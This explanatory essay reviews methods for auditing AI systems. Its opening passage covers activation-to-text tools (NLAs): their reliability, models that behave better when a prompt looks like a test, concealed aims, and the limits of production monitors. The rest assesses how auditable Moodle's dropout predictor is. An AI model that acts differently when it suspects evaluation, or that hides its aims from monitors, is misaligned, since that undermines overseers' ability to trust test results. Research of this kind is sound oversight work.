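NLAs have passed some tests of this kind. Before Claude completed a rhyme, the NLA's text mentioned an intention to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", converted both versions of the text back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests show the activation affects the behaviour, but not that the text describes the activation correctly. An activation that NLAs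 translate as "the model believes this is a test" might only represent that the prompt looks artificial.

This difference matters little for some audits. If a model behaves better when a prompt looks artificial, its test results may not carry over to real use, whether or not it has anything like a belief about being tested. But the difference matters a great deal for a claim that a model knowingly deceived someone, because that claim depends on what the activation represents.

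### How useful are the translations?

NLAs also make false statements about the text that the model has just read, and the rate of false statements doesn't fall with training, according to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026). Bazzani and Mossing reduced these errors by adding a short final stage of training, in which a language model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the NLAs' texts became vague. The reward also covers only verifiable statements, but auditors are usually more interested in statements about the model's reasoning, which are much harder to check.

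Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs on tasks that resemble auditing, using Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. One task asked Qwen to identify a book's period, a blogger's age or an essay writer's native language. For nearly all of the 32 ways of asking the question, Qwen was more accurate with NLA texts than with the original writing. The activations therefore contained information that Qwen could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate from the writing alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might learn more by having it read the transcript.

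Another task, closer to what an auditor needs to know, tested whether the NLA's text revealed the influence of a misleading cue. Qwen answered 30 questions in which a black square marked the correct option, and then one in which the square marked a wrong option. If Qwen chose a wrong answer, the researchers removed the misleading square to see whether the answer changed. Neither their improvements to the method nor training beyond the first 100 rounds helped much. They also cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that several tools for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Auditors who can rerun the model with the changed prompt should do that instead.

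Some evidence is more favourable to NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents equipped with NLAs did better than the alternatives on a benchmark that required investigating a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which outside auditors often lack. Auditors can also compare NLAs with other tools. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces a technique that identifies concepts a model is ready to put into words, including some that never appear in its output. If both tools point to the same concealed aim, auditors have more reason to investigate than either result alone would give them, though both tools could misread the same activation.

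Anthropic's interpretability team is similarly cautious. The company now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can help staff decide which of many conversations to examine, but an auditor still has to check the file system to find out whether an agent deleted a file.

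### Which claims need outcome data

An explanation can support claims about how a model turns inputs into outputs if the auditor has confirmed it by running the model. A student may suspect that the model flagged them because they missed two weeks of logins while in hospital. The auditor can settle this by removing those two weeks and recalculating the score. If the university claims that its model ignores gender, an unchanged score after changing one student's gender is weak evidence, but a zero weight on gender in a logistic regression settles the claim for that model.

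Explanations can also suggest where to look for errors. If inactivity dominates the attributions for part-time students, the auditor might investigate whether evening courses record logins differently. But the auditor needs to know who dropped out to find out whether the model misses dropouts more often among part-time students. Testing a claim that warnings reduce dropout requires both that data and a comparison group.

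More detailed explanations can't replace these data. Suppose two students each have four inactive weeks and one forum post, and one drops out while the other graduates. The model gives both a risk of 65 per cent, with the same explanation for the correct flag and the false alarm.

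## Testing the auditability of Moodle's dropout predictor

Fernsel and colleagues found that an outside auditor of Moodle's dropout predictor can't get outcome data, among other things. They applied their framework to Moodle 4.3 to test whether an audit could succeed, without carrying one out. For each of seven claims about the predictor, they worked out what evidence an auditor would need and checked whether the auditor could obtain it.

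### Seven claims and their evidence

The claim about good predictions comes from a 2018 paper on MoodleHQ's own test of the model, in which Monllaó Olivé and colleagues considered its accuracy and recall "good for a production system". Fernsel and colleagues based the claims about indicators and reduced dropout on Moodle's documentation, and the other four claims on MoodleHQ's published principles for AI.

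| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence available | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The predictions are good enough for real use | Test data with known outcomes, and a site on which to run them | Source code and a basic description of MoodleHQ's test, but no public test data | Not auditable |
| Cognitive depth and social breadth are valid indicators | Studies that support Moodle's definitions, and the indicators' influence on predictions at a live site | An explanation of the theory, but no studies | Not auditable |
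| The predictor reduces dropout in online courses | Studies of its impact | The theory behind the design, but no impact studies | Not auditable |
| Predictions carry a label saying that AI made them | Documentation of what users see | Screenshots | Auditable, rejected |
| Stakeholders can decide whether to use the predictor | Documentation of the settings | Settings for administrators and teachers, but no sign of any for students | Auditable, partly confirmed |
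| The predictor complies with the GDPR | Documentation, organisational processes and source code | Complete source code, but little documentation | Auditable by reading the code, not decided |
| The predictor works equally well for students in different places and with different incomes | Each student's prediction, outcome, location and finances | Source code, but no results by group and no record of finances | Not auditable |

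Only the claims about labelling, choice and data protection are auditable. The other four are about whether the predictor works, helps students and treats them equally, which is what a university most needs to know before using it.

### The three auditable claims

A claim can be auditable even if it is false. The claim about labelling counts as auditable because the screenshots in Moodle's documentation gave Fernsel and colleagues enough evidence to reject it.

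Fernsel and colleagues call the claim about choice partly confirmed. Administrators can turn the predictor on or off and teachers can decide how to use its predictions, but students don't appear to have a way to opt in or out. A separate claim for each group would be clearer, because the evidence seems to contradict only the claim about students. An auditor could check that claim by logging in to a test site as a student.

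The verdict on data protection is more doubtful. The documentation contains little about the GDPR beyond statements that exported data are anonymous and that a site can control who sees the predictions. Fernsel and colleagues conclude that auditors could assess the data protection claim only by analysing the source code. They didn't do this, and the earlier code audit of Moodle was about fairness.

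Even a thorough analysis of the code would leave part of the claim unverified, because each university decides who may see the predictions. Moodle's *Analytics FAQ* explains that teachers and managers can see them by default, but that a site can restrict access to a few people by creating a special role. An auditor can find the default in the code, but not what a particular university chose. The code could settle a narrower claim, such as that the predictor uses only the personal data listed in its documentation.

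### What counts as dropping out

An auditor has to know what the model predicts before testing whether its predictions are good. Moodle's *Students at risk of dropping out* model defines dropping out as having no activity in the final quarter of a course. Sites that record course completion can use completion as the measure of success instead.

Under the standard definition, a student who finishes all the work early counts as a dropout, while one who logs in during the last week and fails the course does not. A model could therefore have high recall for Moodle's "dropouts" and still be poor at finding students who are about to leave university.

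The definition also affects the claim that the predictor reduces dropout. If a teacher's message persuades a student to open one page in the final quarter, Moodle records one fewer dropout, whether or not the student learns anything more. An impact study would need a better outcome measure, such as passing the course.

The claim about good predictions also cannot have a single verdict for every site, because Moodle says the accuracy of the predictions depends on the quality and quantity of a site's data. MoodleHQ's test could at most show that the model worked well on the courses used in the test. Outsiders can read how MoodleHQ trained and tested the model, and roughly what data it used. But Fernsel and colleagues could not find out how complete those data were, how much activity they contained for each student or course, or whether the developers had considered other settings.

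### Are the indicators valid?

Moodle measures cognitive depth on a scale from 0, for a student who has not opened an activity, to 5, for one who has revised or resubmitted work. It then divides the level the student reached by the highest level the activity allows. For example, an assignment allows level 4, so a student who submits it but never reads the feedback reaches level 2 and scores 50 per cent.

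Researchers have usually measured "cognitive presence" by reading and classifying what students write, and they have measured "social presence" with surveys and by analysing discussions. Moodle instead infers both from the kinds of activity a student completes. Under its rules, a student who takes an automatically marked quiz can get the same level of social breadth as one who has interacted with another person.

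Studies that support the theory therefore don't establish that Moodle's scores measure the same things. An auditor with access to a live site could compare Moodle's scores with people's classifications of a sample of forum discussions. But "valid indicators" could also mean that the scores help predict dropout, whatever they measure. To test that, the auditor could compare the errors of a model trained with the indicators and one trained without them. The two tests could give different answers, so the auditor has to decide beforehand which meaning to use.

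### Evaluation mode

Moodle has no interface that gives outside auditors secure access to the predictor. Programmers can extend the analytics through an internal interface, but an administrator has to install what they write. The main built-in tool for testing models is evaluation mode, and Moodle's *Using analytics* recommends running it before putting a model into use.

Evaluation mode trains and tests temporary models ten times on data from finished courses. For each schedule of predictions, such as one after every quarter of a course, it returns the average score and the standard deviation across the ten rounds. It keeps neither the models nor the predictions for individual students, as Fernsel and colleagues point out.

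The average score is a *weighted F1*. This usually means that the software calculates one F1 for dropouts and another for students who stay, and weights each by the number of students:

weighted F1 = (n_dropout × F1_dropout + n_stay × F1_stay) / (n_dropout + n_stay).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 students drop out and a model never flags anyone. Its F1 for dropouts is 0. For students who stay, its precision is 90 per cent and its recall is 100 per cent, so its F1 for them is about 0.95. The weighted F1 is (100 × 0 + 900 × 0.95) / 1,000, or about 0.85. A university could easily mistake this for a good result, even though the model finds no dropouts. The standard deviation wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model that never flags anyone gets much the same score in every round.

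With some machine-learning components, Moodle also returns the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which accounts for all four kinds of result and would expose the problem because it is conventionally 0 for a model that gives everyone the same prediction. But neither measure shows whether the model works equally well for different groups, since that requires the individual predictions.

Even these summary figures are hard for an outsider to get. By default, evaluation mode is available only from the server's command line, so an account on the website isn't enough. An administrator can change this setting, but according to Moodle's documentation, evaluating models through the website isn't feasible on production sites.

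Evaluation mode tests temporary models, but an administrator can partly work around this by exporting a trained model with its weights and importing it into another Moodle site, which can then evaluate that model on its own data. Moodle describes the weights as completely anonymous and safe to share with researchers. If the second site belongs to another university, however, the result shows how well the model works for that university's students. If it is a copy of the original site, the auditor has to remove the courses used to train the model, or the score will probably be too high. In both cases, Moodle returns only summary figures.

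### Missing test data and financial records

An auditor who sets up a test site has no realistic data to run on it, because no suitable student records are public. Standard Moodle also cannot import a test data set directly.

A university's auditor could instead use the live site's predictions, outcomes and user profiles to calculate recall for students in different places. Giving a location is optional, though, and the users who give one may not be typical. Moodle collects nothing about users' finances, so even an auditor with complete access to the site could not test the part of the claim about income unless the university could link the predictions to financial records kept elsewhere.

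### The LALA plugin

Because Moodle is open source, Fernsel and colleagues could add some of what was missing through a plugin called LALA ("Let's audit Learning Analytics"). An administrator installs it and gives someone the auditor role, which lets that person create models and download evidence without other special rights on the site.

The auditor chooses a model configuration and either accepts Moodle's data or selects the data manually. LALA then calculates the indicators, divides the records, trains a model and applies it to the test data. It stores the results of each step:

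- the complete set of calculated indicators;
- the training and test data;
- the trained model;
- its prediction for each student in the test data.

LALA also collects records related to the predictions, such as the user, course and role behind each enrolment. The auditor can download the files and calculate precision and recall for any group identifiable in the records. LALA keeps old configurations even if someone deletes them from Moodle, so a later auditor can repeat the test. Auditors can also import their own test data, so they can compare several models on the same students.

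To protect privacy, LALA replaces identifying details with pseudonyms. It also stops and deletes what it has collected if the data concern fewer than three users. This threshold is low because someone who knows two of three students can easily work out which record belongs to the third. The rule also applies only to the data set as a whole, so a file about 200 students would pass even if just one of them came from a particular country, and that student might be easy to recognise.

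LALA would help most with the claims about good predictions and equal performance, but only if a university has given the auditor access to its site. It can't supply public test data, students' financial records, or the comparison group needed to show that the predictor reduces dropout.

The most serious gap is that LALA trains new models from a site's configuration instead of testing the model that already warns teachers. Fernsel and colleagues list direct predictions with trained models among the features they still have to add. A new model trained on similar data approximates the deployed model better than a summary score does, but its weights may still differ. An auditor who finds a bias in the new model should compare its predictions with the warnings that teachers received.

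In February 2024, Fernsel released version 4.0.1 of the plugin *Let's audit Learning Analytics* (Fernsel, 2024) as a test version for Moodle 4.0 to 4.3. It was still the latest release two years later. According to the plugin's page in Moodle's plugin directory, 17 sites use it.

### Changes since Moodle 4.3

Moodle 4.3 could train either a logistic regression or a small neural network. The developers removed the logistic regression from the standard installation for version 5.0 because the software library it depended on was no longer maintained and they lacked the resources to maintain it themselves. In Moodle's entry for this change, *Remove mlbackend_php plugin from core*, a developer doubted that many sites used the component but knew of no statistics.

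The neural network became the default, but it needs separate software that many administrators may not have set up. New Moodle sites therefore start with analytics switched off. Moodle's *Re-enable Analytics on install* describes a request to change this, but nobody was working on it in November 2025. Moodle also switches analytics off when a site that relied on logistic regression upgrades, unless the administrator has reinstalled the missing component.

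This makes the predictor harder to audit in two ways. A neural network's weights are much harder to interpret than those of a logistic regression. LALA also works only with logistic regression, so updating it for current versions of Moodle would take more than changing a version number. An auditor who wants to rerun an old prediction may also need the component that Moodle removed.

Moodle 5.3, released on 5 October 2026, includes reports that show teachers and students how they use AI in a course, but the announcement doesn't mention labels on dropout predictions. Moodle's *New for administrators* describes access tokens for a new interface that lets other software connect to Moodle. An auditor might eventually use such an interface, but the list of changes doesn't mention the predictor or its evaluation mode.

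The verdicts for version 4.3 therefore may not apply to a site that runs version 5.3. The auditor first has to establish whether the site uses the predictor and, if so, with which kind of model. The documentation isn't a reliable guide to this because it still lists logistic regression as an option without mentioning that the standard installation no longer includes it.

### A research prototype with narrower claims

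In the 2024 version of their framework, Fernsel and colleagues also examined a research prototype by Zhidkikh and colleagues. It predicts dropout from an introductory computer science course, using records of students' activity and what they report about their own motivation and aptitude. Its developers claim that:

- it makes strong predictions;
- combining the two kinds of data improves accuracy early in the course;
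- it helps to detect struggling students in time to support them;
- the models are transparent;
- the approach puts privacy first.

These claims concern one course at one university in one period. The developers published their code and enough data to run it, and they compared the model's accuracy with and without students' own reports. An outsider can repeat that comparison, so the claim about combining the data is much easier to check than MoodleHQ's claim about good predictions.

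Fernsel and colleagues conclude that the article and code are enough to audit the developers' claims about the prototype. Their own findings don't support this for the privacy claim, because they marked all the evidence for it as incomplete and acknowledge that an auditor would need more information about the design and the organisation's processes. By the standard they applied to Moodle, the privacy claim should have failed.

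The transparency claim is auditable, but its truth depends on who has to understand the model, so an expert could confirm it and a teacher could reasonably reject it. The developers preferred logistic regression partly because its weights are easy to read, but they concede that the results aren't explainable to teachers.

Test results can support the claim about helping struggling students if it means only that the model finds them. If it means that more of them pass because of the early support, the auditor needs a comparison group. The research the developers cite on early support can make that benefit plausible, but it doesn't measure this prototype's effect.

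Narrow claims and public data make the prototype easier to audit than Moodle. But Fernsel and colleagues note that the prototype's documentation doesn't describe the structure of the learning platform's data. An auditor can repeat the original analysis but would have trouble testing the model on another course.

### Weaknesses of the method

The verdict on the prototype exposes the framework's main weakness, which is that it has no rule for deciding when evidence is sufficient. Auditors mark evidence as complete or incomplete and then use their judgement. A strict rule that every necessary piece must be complete would give very different results:

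| System | Auditable according to Fernsel and colleagues | Auditable under the strict rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moodle's predictor | 3 of 7 claims | 2 of 7 claims |
| Research prototype | 5 of 5 claims | 1 of 5 claims |

Under the strict rule, Moodle would lose the claim about data protection because its documentation is incomplete. The prototype would keep only the claim about transparency. This rule is too severe, since complete source code can make up for a poor manual. It would be better to decide which combinations of evidence would be enough for each claim before looking at the evidence.

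The fraction of auditable claims also depends on how the auditor divides the claims. If the auditor splits the claim about choice into three, one each for administrators, teachers and students, Moodle's result rises from three of seven (43 per cent) to five of nine (56 per cent), even though Moodle itself has not changed. The fraction is therefore a poor way to compare systems. It also gives a claim about a label on a screen the same weight as a claim about equal treatment.

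Another auditor might not reach the same verdicts. Fernsel and colleagues developed the framework, worded the claims and applied it themselves, and report no test of whether independent auditors would agree. Such a test would need many more than seven claims. Suppose two auditors each judge three of Moodle's claims auditable, and they agree on five of the seven. They would agree on about half by chance alone. *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for this, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it would be

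κ = (5/7 − 25/49) / (1 − 25/49) ≈ 0.42.

This is only moderate agreement, and one more disagreement would reduce it considerably.

The team also knew Moodle well by the time they published the framework. MoodleMoot's *In Fair Models We Trust* describes a 2023 talk in which they presented the plugin and explained that Moodle didn't store the evidence needed to check fairness. Fernsel and colleagues say that their framework predicted the obstacles an audit would meet, but they had already met some of those obstacles themselves. A better test would be to give the framework to auditors who have never worked with Moodle, then see whether a full audit runs into the obstacles they predict.

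A verdict should also say which auditor it applies to. Fernsel and colleagues judged the evidence for the indicators insufficient partly because access to a live site could be hard to get. A university's own auditor may already have that access. That auditor could also test the predictions on the university's finished courses, but could not easily show that the predictor reduces dropout.

Fernsel and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the institution that would run the system. A university may have made its own promises to students, which could add claims to the list. It may also have records of why it adopted the predictor, what training teachers received and what they did with the warnings, which could add evidence. Leaving out the university matters most for data protection, which depends heavily on its decisions, and for reduced dropout, which depends on how teachers respond.

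Finally, the test takes time, particularly if nobody has written down the claims or collected the evidence. Fernsel and colleagues expect better audits to be worth the effort, but they don't report how many hours they spent on Moodle. An auditor can save some of that time by first checking for missing evidence that would make a claim undecidable. For the claim about income, this means asking the university, before reading any of Moodle's source code, whether it has financial records that it could link to the predictions.
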